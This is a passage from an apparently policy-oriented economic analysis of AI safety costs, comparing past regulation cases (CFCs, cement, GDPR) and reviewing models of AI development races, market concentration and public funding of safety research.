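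DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use by 1999. Later amendments tightened this to an almost complete ban from 1996. Developing countries got more time, and from 1990 a fund that rich countries paid for helped them switch.

The standard therefore rose several times, but not every firm had access to the technology for making the main new refrigerant, HFC-134a. The molecule was old, but DuPont, the British company ICI and a few others used patents and secrecy to protect the valuable knowledge of how to make it cheaply. In a 1998 study of India's experience, Jayashree Watal reported that a supplier asked an Indian firm for $25 million for the technology, when the firm thought $2 million to $8 million was fair.

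Historians and participants disagree about why DuPont changed its position. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that it expected to profit from a ban because its research strength would help it sell substitutes at higher prices than CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some European producers suspected their American rivals of secretly developing substitutes, but he thought they were wrong.

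The dates don't fit well with a long-planned scheme. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and nine days later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. But a company can be persuaded by science and still prefer a rule that suits it. DuPont also feared the United States would act alone, which would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

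One substitute, ordinary hydrocarbon gases, was open to anyone. In 1992 Greenpeace worked with a small, struggling East German manufacturer, later called Foron, on a refrigerator that used them, and encouraged other companies to copy it. Germany's larger manufacturers soon did. The technique did not save Foron, which went bankrupt in 1996.

### Entry costs in the cement industry

American cement makers had to meet stricter rules after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, and they had no cheap new technique for doing so. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) estimates how this changed competition. Cement is heavy and expensive to move by road, so a few plants usually supply each region, and one new competitor can greatly affect prices.

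Companies do not publish what it costs them to enter a market, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour. He first estimated how firms' decisions to open, close or expand plants depended on the capacity already in their market. He then worked out what costs would make those decisions the most profitable ones, assuming each firm anticipated its rivals' likely reactions. He compared the results from before and after the amendments to find which costs had changed.

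According to Ryan, the main effect of the amendments was a significant rise in the sunk cost of entry, the money a firm spends to start up and can't recover if it leaves. As a result, buyers and sellers of cement together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. That estimate leaves out the health benefits of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the amendments were a mistake.

Ryan also found that a simple estimate of compliance costs gives the wrong sign for the effect on existing firms. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a plant earns $30 million a year alone in its market and $10 million with one competitor, and investors value a permanent yearly profit at ten times its size. A competitor that can enter for $70 million expects profits worth $100 million, so it enters, and the first plant is also worth $100 million.

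Now suppose a new rule costs each plant $2 million a year and raises the cost of entry to $90 million. The competitor's profits would be worth only $80 million, so it stays out. The existing plant pays the $2 million but now earns $28 million a year and is worth $280 million. An analyst who counted only compliance costs would report that the rule cost the plant $20 million. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this result, although the existing plant would benefit even if it had lobbied against the rule.

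If the rule had raised running costs but not the cost of entry, the competitor would still have entered, since $80 million is more than $70 million. Tests that an AI developer must pass before it can sell anything resemble the cost of entry, while running a classifier on each query resembles the yearly cost. Ryan's results suggest that the tests are the greater concern. But AI firms otherwise have little in common with cement plants. A new developer can sell worldwide from its first day, and the leading models are replaced within months, while a cement plant lasts for decades.

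### Europe's privacy law and the largest suppliers

A costly rule can also help large firms by changing which suppliers customers choose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force from 25 May 2018, limits how firms use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It affected almost every commercial website, because websites share visitors' data with outside suppliers that sell advertising, host videos or count visits.

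*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018. The software appeared to be a user in France and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the market was 17 percent more concentrated. The peer-reviewed version (2023) gives the same figures.

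Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the squares. Suppose one large supplier serves 60 websites and four small ones serve 10 each. Concentration is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. If every supplier loses 3 websites, the number of websites served falls by 15 percent, but the large supplier's share rises from 60 to 67 percent. Concentration rises by 19 percent, to about 0.48, because the small suppliers each lose 30 percent of their customers and the large one loses only 5 percent.

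In the actual data, Google and Facebook accounted for the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the largest suppliers because their products were better or because they seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. The increase was no greater at sites that asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices seem to have caused it.

By the end of 2018, total use of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, however, there were still 6 percent fewer connections between sites and suppliers than before the law, and concentration was 6.3 percent higher.

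The rebound has two plausible explanations. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely ignore parts of the law. Websites had also been adding suppliers for over a decade, and that growth could hide a lasting effect of the law. The law affected so many sites around the world that Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group for measuring this trend. They put more weight on the one-week results because a slow trend changes little in a week.

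A bank or hospital buying an AI model under a vague safety law might behave like these websites. It can't easily judge whether a small developer's safeguards are adequate, and nobody will blame it much for choosing OpenAI. This would hurt entrants even if complying with the law cost them nothing.

### Compliance costs by firm size

American data suggest that the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size, as they would if compliance were purely a fixed cost. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) combined records of the jobs at individual workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate the share of each firm's wages spent on complying with regulations. Between 2002 and 2014 the average was 1.34 to 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work. For a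 firm with a wage bill of $50 million, that is $670,000 to $1.67 million a year.

The share peaked at firms with around 500 employees. In the later journal version, Trebbi and Zhang estimated that it was about 47 percent higher at these firms than at the smallest ones. In an earlier version, they found that these medium-sized firms spent nearly 40 percent more than small or large ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. This is probably because many rules exempt the smallest firms, and the largest can spread the cost of a compliance department over more business.

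An AI law with a size threshold could produce the same pattern. The hardest-hit developers would be those just large enough to need audits and a compliance team but without enough revenue to cover the cost. Making duties grow gradually with revenue would reduce this effect, while a single cut-off would give developers a reason to stay just below it.

The measure doesn't count work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants, though *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a Cato Institute summary of the research, cites surveys that put outside advisers at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. Wages are also a poor guide to costs in AI, where developers spend so much on computing. And the data include only firms that exist, so a company that a rule stops from ever starting, as Ryan's results suggest can happen, never appears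 among the small firms with low compliance costs.

### How AI differs from these industries

Let's Encrypt is the most encouraging case for entrants, but a website certificate is much simpler than a safe AI model. Certificates share a format, and a browser can check one for free in a fraction of a second. Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe. Even after Anthropic's red-teaming, the failure rate of its classifiers remained uncertain, and the results may not hold for its next model.

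A website certificate also proves less than many people think. It shows that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls its address, but the site may still be a fraud. Aas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, use HTTPS. Customers might similarly take an AI certificate to mean that a model is safe when it confirms only that the developer has installed a classifier, which is easy to check.

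Browser makers also enforced web security, and AI has no equivalent enforcer. A few companies make nearly all browsers, so they could warn visitors about any unencrypted site. Cloud companies that host AI models could do something similar, but not for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Sharing the cost looks like less of a problem, since a free safeguard with a budget of $3 million would cost $3,000 per firm if a thousand AI firms used it. But a certificate works on any website, whereas an entrant would probably spend far more than $3,000 adapting a safeguard to its own model.

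Let's Encrypt also succeeded partly because it worked with browsers people already had. DANE, a proposal for securing websites that appeared three years before Let's Encrypt launched, had hardly any users in 2019. Browser makers and websites each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. Even cheap AI safety tools could have the same problem if they don't work together.

The makers of CFC substitutes had to solve difficult chemistry, but no one was trying to defeat their products. People do try to defeat AI safeguards, so a technique that is cheap and adequate this year may need replacing next year.

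None of these cases shows what happens when safety becomes cheap but nobody raises the standard, which is the situation in much of AI today. The privacy law may most resemble the AI rules now under discussion, because websites couldn't be sure what it required and regulators rarely enforced it.

| Case | Was the cheaper technique open to all? | Did the required standard rise? | Who gained | Prediction for AI |
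|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Yes | Yes, after certificates became free | Small websites, which caught up in security | Entrants can meet a rising standard if a free tool works with their systems and their suppliers install it |
| CFC substitutes | Mostly no, apart from hydrocarbon refrigerators | Yes, several times | Large chemical companies that owned the new processes | Strict rules favour leaders that own the cheapest safeguards, unless entrants can get a licence or an open alternative |
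| Cement | No cheap technique appeared | Yes | Existing plants, because fewer competitors entered | Expensive tests before launch keep new developers out, even if incumbents complain about the cost |
| EU privacy law | No cheap technique appeared | Yes, but the rules were vague and regulators rarely enforced them | Google and Facebook, mostly for a short time | Business customers move towards famous suppliers when they can't judge who complies |
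| US compliance costs by size | Varied by rule | Varied by rule | The smallest and largest firms, which spend a smaller share of wages | The burden is heaviest for medium-sized developers, particularly those just above a legal threshold |

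## Whether a smaller gap makes AI safer

Free website certificates made small sites safer without making anyone else less safe. Cheaper AI safety techniques may work differently, because AI developers race one another to build systems that could harm people who never chose to use them. A developer that saves money because safety techniques are cheaper can spend it on moving faster. Helping entrants could therefore narrow the gap while putting the public in more danger.

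### Three separate goals

Arguments for helping entrants often treat three goals as one. The first is more competition, meaning more firms have a real chance of winning customers. The second is for more developers to use good safeguards. The third is less total risk, meaning a lower chance that any AI system causes a disaster.

Suppose a leading developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and nine entrants with weaker safeguards have a 2 percent chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁹, or 17.5 percent. The leader then publishes its safeguards, and the entrants become as safe as the leader. Nine more firms later enter because safety is now cheap.

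| | Developers | Risk per entrant | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 10 | 2% | 17.5% |
| After publication | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| After nine more firms enter | 19 | 1% | 17.4% |

By the end, every developer follows the best practice and there are almost twice as many competitors, but total risk has returned to its starting level. The example assumes that a developer takes the same risks no matter how many rivals it has. Economists who model AI races mostly drop that assumption.

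### How developers can use up a safety gain

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on sale are as dangerous as before.

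The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But the developer can instead raise performance and keep more of the old risk, which economists call risk compensation. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets may cause a little of it, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Competition makes risk compensation worse for AI, because a developer that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to one that uses some of it for performance.

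A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two identical developers each choose a performance level, p. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability cp, where c is the danger that comes with each unit of performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the two firms' combined performance, and the prize is worth nothing after a disaster. If the rival's performance is q, each developer therefore maximises

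(1 − cp) × p/(p + q)

When neither developer can gain by changing its choice, 1/(2p) = c/(1 − cp). The left side is the proportional gain in a developer's chance of winning from slightly more performance, and the right side is the proportional loss in its chance of avoiding a disaster. The risk of disaster, cp, is therefore one-third, whatever the value of c. If a breakthrough halves c, both developers double their performance and the risk stays the same.

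Developers can't raise performance forever, though. Suppose 1 is the highest level that current technology allows:

| Danger per unit of performance (c) | Performance chosen | Risk | Risk if developers ignore safety and always choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The first halving of c does not make careful developers safer, but the second does because they reach the limit. Developers that ignore safety are already at the limit, so every improvement makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation also concludes from the full model that small improvements help most when companies are not safety-conscious, and that only large ones are sure to help when companies are holding back. A breakthrough that also raises the limit would bring back some risk compensation.

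One reason to spread cheap techniques to careless entrants is that an entrant already pushing performance as far as its budget allows has little room to speed up, while a careful incumbent may have plenty. The argument weakens if the entrant is limited by money, because it can then use what it saves on safety to buy more computing power.

A breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under two restrictive conditions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The improvement has to work at every level of performance, and the model has to use a particular formula to decide who wins. In the simplified version, risk rises if the chance of winning depends on the absolute size of a developer's lead instead of its share of total performance. For example, if each unit of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 7.4 and performance has no limit, cutting c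 from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the risk from 20 to 60 percent. This happens because a unit of lead is worth as much at high performance as at low, and developers give up less safety to gain it after the breakthrough.

### Which developer to subsidise

If a funder can help only one developer, it might seem obvious to choose the careful one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this is often wrong. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

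p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing a developer uses for performance and safety, and B and A are how productively it uses them. The powers β and α set how fast performance and safety grow with computing. Safety is measured in odds, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The parameter θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax. Performance determines who is likely to win, and if a disaster happens, every developer loses the prize and suffers an extra penalty.

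Cheaper computing for all developers can make AI safer or less safe, depending on θ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and developers respond to a lower price by doubling all their computing. The odds of safety then change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If they start at 9 to 1, they fall to about 6.4 to 1 when θ is 2 and rise to about 10.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5.

If the prize has a fixed size, an enormous subsidy to one developer always makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But if the developer also gains from having better AI sooner, it has a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals.

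Smaller subsidies are harder to judge. Jensen and colleagues mostly tested a subsidy that halved the price of computing for one of two developers:

| How the developers differ | Safer choice if either can cause a disaster | Safer choice if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at producing performance | The weaker one if θ is low, the stronger one if θ is high | The stronger one, unless θ is below −1 |
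| One believes safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | The cautious one, if their beliefs differ enough |
| One expects a disaster to cost it more | The less worried one if θ is low; unclear if θ is high | Much the same, with some exceptions when θ is near zero |

The weaker developer most resembles an entrant. When θ is high, which Jensen and colleagues think is probably the more realistic case, subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners on safety, while subsidising the stronger one reduces the competitive pressure on it. When θ is very high, it is safest to subsidise neither.

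The result for the less worried developer comes from how each firm reacts to falling behind. A careless developer cuts its safety spending sharply to catch up, while a careful one cuts less. Subsidising the careful developer can therefore lead its careless rival to cut safety so much that the careful developer's extra safety spending doesn't offset the danger. Subsidising the careless developer reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, and its careful rival cuts safety only a little in response.

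Which of these effects is larger depends on the parameters. In one example, the careful developer expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival did, and subsidising the rival was safer at every value of θ. When Jensen and colleagues made safety ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, subsidising the careful developer became safer at high values of θ. They checked their claims by computer at a limited set of values but did not prove them. Developers in their model also can't enter or leave the race, so it doesn't cover a subsidy that brings in a new firm.

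In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the work, Jensen adds that safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a small lead, because developers that are behind may give up safety for a chance to catch up. He thinks discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices. Developers can use cheap computing for either safety or performance. A free safeguard classifier can't directly improve performance, but it frees up money that the developer can spend on performance.

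### Races with more developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how the number of leading developers affects their speed. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing for safety and chooses how much to use for making its models more capable. A head start improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them.

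Each developer ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. In Gan's model, it accepts one more month of delay only if the delay cuts its cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ is how strongly a head start affects the prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers, the required cut is 5.0 percentage points for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. A rule that bound every developer to the same speed would require only 0.25, because nobody could win the prize by speeding up.

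| | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the prize contest so that three developers would spend half their computing on capability. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. The model also assumes that all developers are equal, so it fits an entrant that reaches the frontier much better than one that stays a year behind.

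By design, adding a developer doesn't add danger at a given speed, so the whole increase in the table comes from faster racing. If each new developer also brings its own danger, the developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers. He cites a related finding from the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

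Gan also finds partial risk compensation. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and three developers keep their old speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But they speed up, devoting 61 percent of their computing to capability instead of 50, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tested, faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Most of the gain remains, unlike in the simplified tradeoff example, where developers that weren't at the limit offset all of it.

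A small enough gap can also remove the reason to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. Gan also counts only the danger that developers lose control of their AI, and leaves out the danger that people might use the published findings to do harm.

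### When faster safety research ends a race

Cheaper safety research should let safety catch up with capability sooner. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether that is enough to stop two firms from racing. In its model, each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

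Suppose the risk of disaster jumps to a constant rate, λ, as soon as a firm gets ahead of safety research. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms won't hold back permanently. If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer a stable outcome. Between the two values, the firms may race or advance together at the speed of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3, safety research at half the firms' top speed can't stop the race, because the lower value is 0.5, which is above λ. At 0.8 of top speed, the two values are 0.2 and 0.4, so either outcome is possible. At 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2, both below λ, so constant racing is no longer stable.

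The result is less hopeful if the danger starts at zero and grows with the firms' lead over safety research. A small lead is then almost harmless, and racing can remain stable even when safety research moves nearly as fast as the firms do. The firms may need to agree to slow down. Cheaper safety makes such an agreement easier to keep but does not guarantee one.

When the two firms in the model hold back, the leader waits for the follower to catch up and they then advance together, so restraint can go with a smaller capability gap. Restraint also depends on the firms seeing each other's progress. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months while safety advances at half speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each firm could shorten that delay. Their model leaves out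 where safety progress comes from, and it has only two firms, so it can't be used to predict what a third would do.

### Firms that build on the same model

Competition looks better for safety among firms that build products on someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday failures, such as toxic answers or bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, but not catastrophes. One provider sells its model to several competing firms. The provider can train the model on more safety data, and each firm can then add its own. The firms pay for any accidents, so a safer firm has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

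Each firm therefore gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does. Tsoy's formulas put the ratio at

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each firm collects about 1.5 times as much data as would maximise the industry's total profit.

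More competition doesn't always make AI safer, because each firm sells less when it has more rivals and so has less reason to invest in safety. With the same numbers, each firm collects about 17 percent less safety data in a market of five firms than in a market of two.

The provider may invest too little because it must bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit to its customers. The customers would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. If the provider invests more, the firms cut back on their own safety data, but total safety doesn't fall.

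If safety data becomes half as expensive, the firms in this example collect 41 percent more of it and have 29 percent fewer accidents. Risk compensation doesn't occur because Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes a product less useful. That assumption seems reasonable for a travel chatbot but much less so for safeguards that block legitimate work on biology or computer security.

### An experiment on falling behind

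Models assume that developers respond to competition in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an online study released in July 2026. They analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs, each taking the role of a company.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 points, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for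 example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60 percent, and an earlier test of players' willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

A later search of the data found that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high right after the opponent chose it, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

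The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one full version of the analysis, a barely statistically significant result (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was smaller and not significant. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, each step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

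These findings are also correlations. The experiment varied the maximum risk but not the distance between players, so it can't show that narrowing a gap makes anyone behave more safely. Online participants playing for a small prize also may not act like company managers. But if the copying effect also occurs in companies, one entrant's care or carelessness could spread to its rivals.

### The costs of concentration

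The race models make a market with one dominant developer look attractive. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, acknowledge that a leader with few rivals may take more care over safety because it has less reason to rush, but they also describe the harms. Training a leading model is expensive, while each extra answer is cheap, so the market tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone at the lowest cost. That supplier could raise prices, restrict access, and favour its own products over those of firms that build on its model.

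Three years later, the market is concentrated but not a monopoly. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, and customers can choose from many models that are a few months behind the best.

Concentration also brings political power. Vipra and Korinek warn of regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the regulators that oversee them. Plans for a standards body led by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the same fear. Vipra and Korinek's paper comes from the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon and says its donors don't influence its findings.

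A leader with no serious rivals may also lower its standards. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a monopoly's safety depends on the developer fearing a disaster. If a disaster would cost society $100 billion but could cost the company at most $10 billion, the company has reason to spend on prevention as if the harm were only $10 billion. Customers who can't easily switch also have little power to demand more safety, as in Burnat and Davidson's model. But Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause.

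Vipra and Korinek propose keeping the market open to new firms by policing tactics such as predatory pricing, and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and reliability. A market can be open without many developers racing at the frontier. A rival a few months behind may be enough to worry a leader that treats its customers badly, and that rival can use the leader's published safety techniques without joining the race.

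Dependence on one supplier also creates a single point of failure. If every hospital uses the same model, and that model has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious fault, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all the hospitals fail together. If the hospitals are spread evenly over five such models with independent faults, the chance that at least one model fails is 4.9 percent, but a failure usually affects only a fifth of the hospitals. The expected number of hospital failures is the same, but the second arrangement is much easier to manage because the other hospitals can take the patients. Assuming independent faults is optimistic, since developers train on similar data and copy one another's methods.

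The same arithmetic works against having more developers if a single failure could harm everyone. The relevant figure is then the 4.9 percent, which grows with each developer capable of causing such a failure. Entrants that make chatbots for hospitals or travel agencies help protect against outages and high prices. But if an entrant is about to match the most dangerous abilities of the leading models, it is much less clear that helping it catch up makes anyone safer.

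## Safety research as a public good

Governments and charities already pay for some AI safety research, and they could also pay for work that makes safety cheaper for firms with smaller budgets than the leaders. Economists often justify this kind of spending by calling the research a public good. One person's use of a public good, such as a street light, doesn't deplete it, and nobody can keep others from using it. Use doesn't deplete a club good either, but its owner can restrict it to members, as with subscription television.

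### Which safety work is a public good

| Output | Does use deplete it? | Can the owner keep others out? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | No | No | Public good |
| Shared test suite | Slowly, if the questions leak into models' training data | Until the owner publishes it | Public good if anyone can download it, club good if users must apply |
| Hosted safeguard | Yes, because each query uses computing power | Yes | Paid service |
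| Collection of attacks | Not when defenders use it, but a leak helps attackers | Until it leaks | Club good |
| Experiments on an unreleased model | Access is scarce, but the findings don't run out | Yes | Private access, with findings that the owner can publish or keep |

Publishing a club good turns it into a public good permanently. A developer that wrongly withholds a test suite can easily release the suite a year later, but one that wrongly publishes a collection of attacks can't undo the mistake.

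The hosted safeguard, a classifier that a supplier runs for other firms, is furthest from a public good, though it may resemble Let's Encrypt. Issuing a website certificate costs almost nothing, but a classifier has to process every conversation. A supplier running Anthropic's two-stage design for other firms could not use the cheaper probe, which works only on the model it was built for. By Anthropic's figures, the two-stage version would add about 6.6 percent to the inference bill (27.8 percent of the original classifiers' 23.7 percent). For an entrant that spends $50 million a year on inference, that would be about $3.3 million of computing. Twenty such entrants would use $66 million of computing, which somebody would have to pay for every year.

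### The argument for public funding

The argument for paying for cost-cutting safety research with public money has five premises:

1. Firms do too little of it because the benefits spill over to rivals.
2. Public money adds research and does not replace what firms would have done anyway.
3. Entrants can use the results.
4. Openness helps defenders more than attackers and does not mainly speed up AI capabilities.
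5. A smaller gap between incumbents and entrants is worth having.

All five can hold for one technique and fail for another, so a funder has to ask about each project separately.

### Do firms underinvest?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that firms do too little safety research, at least when the work is exploratory. Economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets. Basic research also costs the same however many firms use it, and the firm that does it pays the whole cost in advance but gets only part of the benefit, so it has too little incentive to do enough.

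Trout's case for public funding excludes safety work that improves the product. Companies have refined RLHF extensively without any subsidy, and a firm that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals. He thinks public grants "remain essential" for exploratory work, such as controlling AI systems that developers don't trust and testing models for dangerous abilities, both very young fields.

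Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks comes partly from a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent of whom wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the question also mentioned more common, less serious problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more research, but fewer wanted "much more". He infers that the neglected risks are the catastrophic ones. He also cites press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI.

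This evidence fits underinvestment, but it doesn't show that spillovers are the cause. A company that rushes its tests to launch before a rival would probably still rush them if the tests were free. Trout also blames the race for market share. Where the race is the cause, a grant will produce a technique that companies won't take the time to use. A rule may work better, since in Tsoy's model of a supplier selling to competing firms, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

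One reply to Trout is that large firms already fund and publish a good deal of this work. Strauss and colleagues found that five companies wrote about a third of the safety papers they counted. Leading firms also have a strong reason to fund some cost-cutting research on their own. In the earlier hypothetical example, a $20 million method saved the incumbent about $2.25 billion a year, so the incumbent would fund that research even if every rival copied the result the next day.

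Leaders have no such reason to make the result easy for others to use. Suppose a toolkit that lets entrants adopt the method costs $20 million a year to build and maintain. In the same example, each entrant with a $50 million inference bill would save $9.35 million by using it. Four entrants would together save $37.4 million, almost twice the cost, but none would build it alone, and the incumbent would gain nothing. Three of them could share the cost, but each would rather be the fourth, which uses the toolkit without paying.

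Underinvestment is therefore most likely in work that only entrants need, such as adapting a technique to open models, writing policies that any firm can use, and keeping free tools up to date. It is least likely in research that lowers a leader's own running costs.

### Does public money add research?

If a grant pays for work that a company would have done anyway, the public has only saved the company some money. Economists call this crowding out. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, tries to prevent it in its Challenge Fund. According to its *Grants* page, applicants must offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", and only universities and non-profit organisations can apply.

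Money seems to be scarcer than willing researchers. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, received over 800 applications and funded about 60 projects, or roughly 7.5 percent. But some of the rejected projects were probably weak, and others may have found money elsewhere.

Even a grant to a university can crowd out company research if it pays for researchers whom the company can't replace. Suppose a programme funds 60 researchers, and 20 of them would otherwise have done similar work at a developer that leaves their jobs unfilled. The programme has added the work of only 40 people, so it has spent 1.5 times as much per added researcher as per researcher funded.

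Companies' donations may also replace research they would have funded anyway. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). If OpenAI cut its own alignment budget by the same amount, the project added at most £21.4 million to alignment funding. OpenAI says the donation complements its internal work, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check. Even if OpenAI did cut its budget, the donation would have moved research from the company to independent teams, which matters if those teams publish more.

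Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in AI safety. Crowding out should be smallest for work that only entrants need, because companies have little incentive to do that work themselves.

### Can entrants use the results?

Entrants can use working tools much more easily than papers, and have left some free techniques unused. A funder who wants to help them should therefore pay to maintain and adapt techniques as well as discover them. François and colleagues describe lower barriers to adopting safeguards as a powerful lever alongside regulation.

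The choice of technique also matters, especially for firms that build on someone else's closed model. Some suppliers don't disclose the probabilities their models assign to answers. As François and colleagues note, outsiders then can't calculate some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy. These firms could use a monitor that needs only the model's input and output text. The industry's AI Safety Fund has given Apollo Research a grant for a project of this kind.

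### Does openness help defenders more?

Supporters of openness often point to computer security. François and colleagues quote CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which reports a "general consensus" among security experts that openly available security tools help defenders more than attackers. Attackers often get the tools anyway, while open access lets defenders study them and repair their systems.

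The comparison works well for safeguard classifiers and testing software, but less well for biology, where defenders can't update human immune systems overnight, and for open-weight models, which their developers can't recall.

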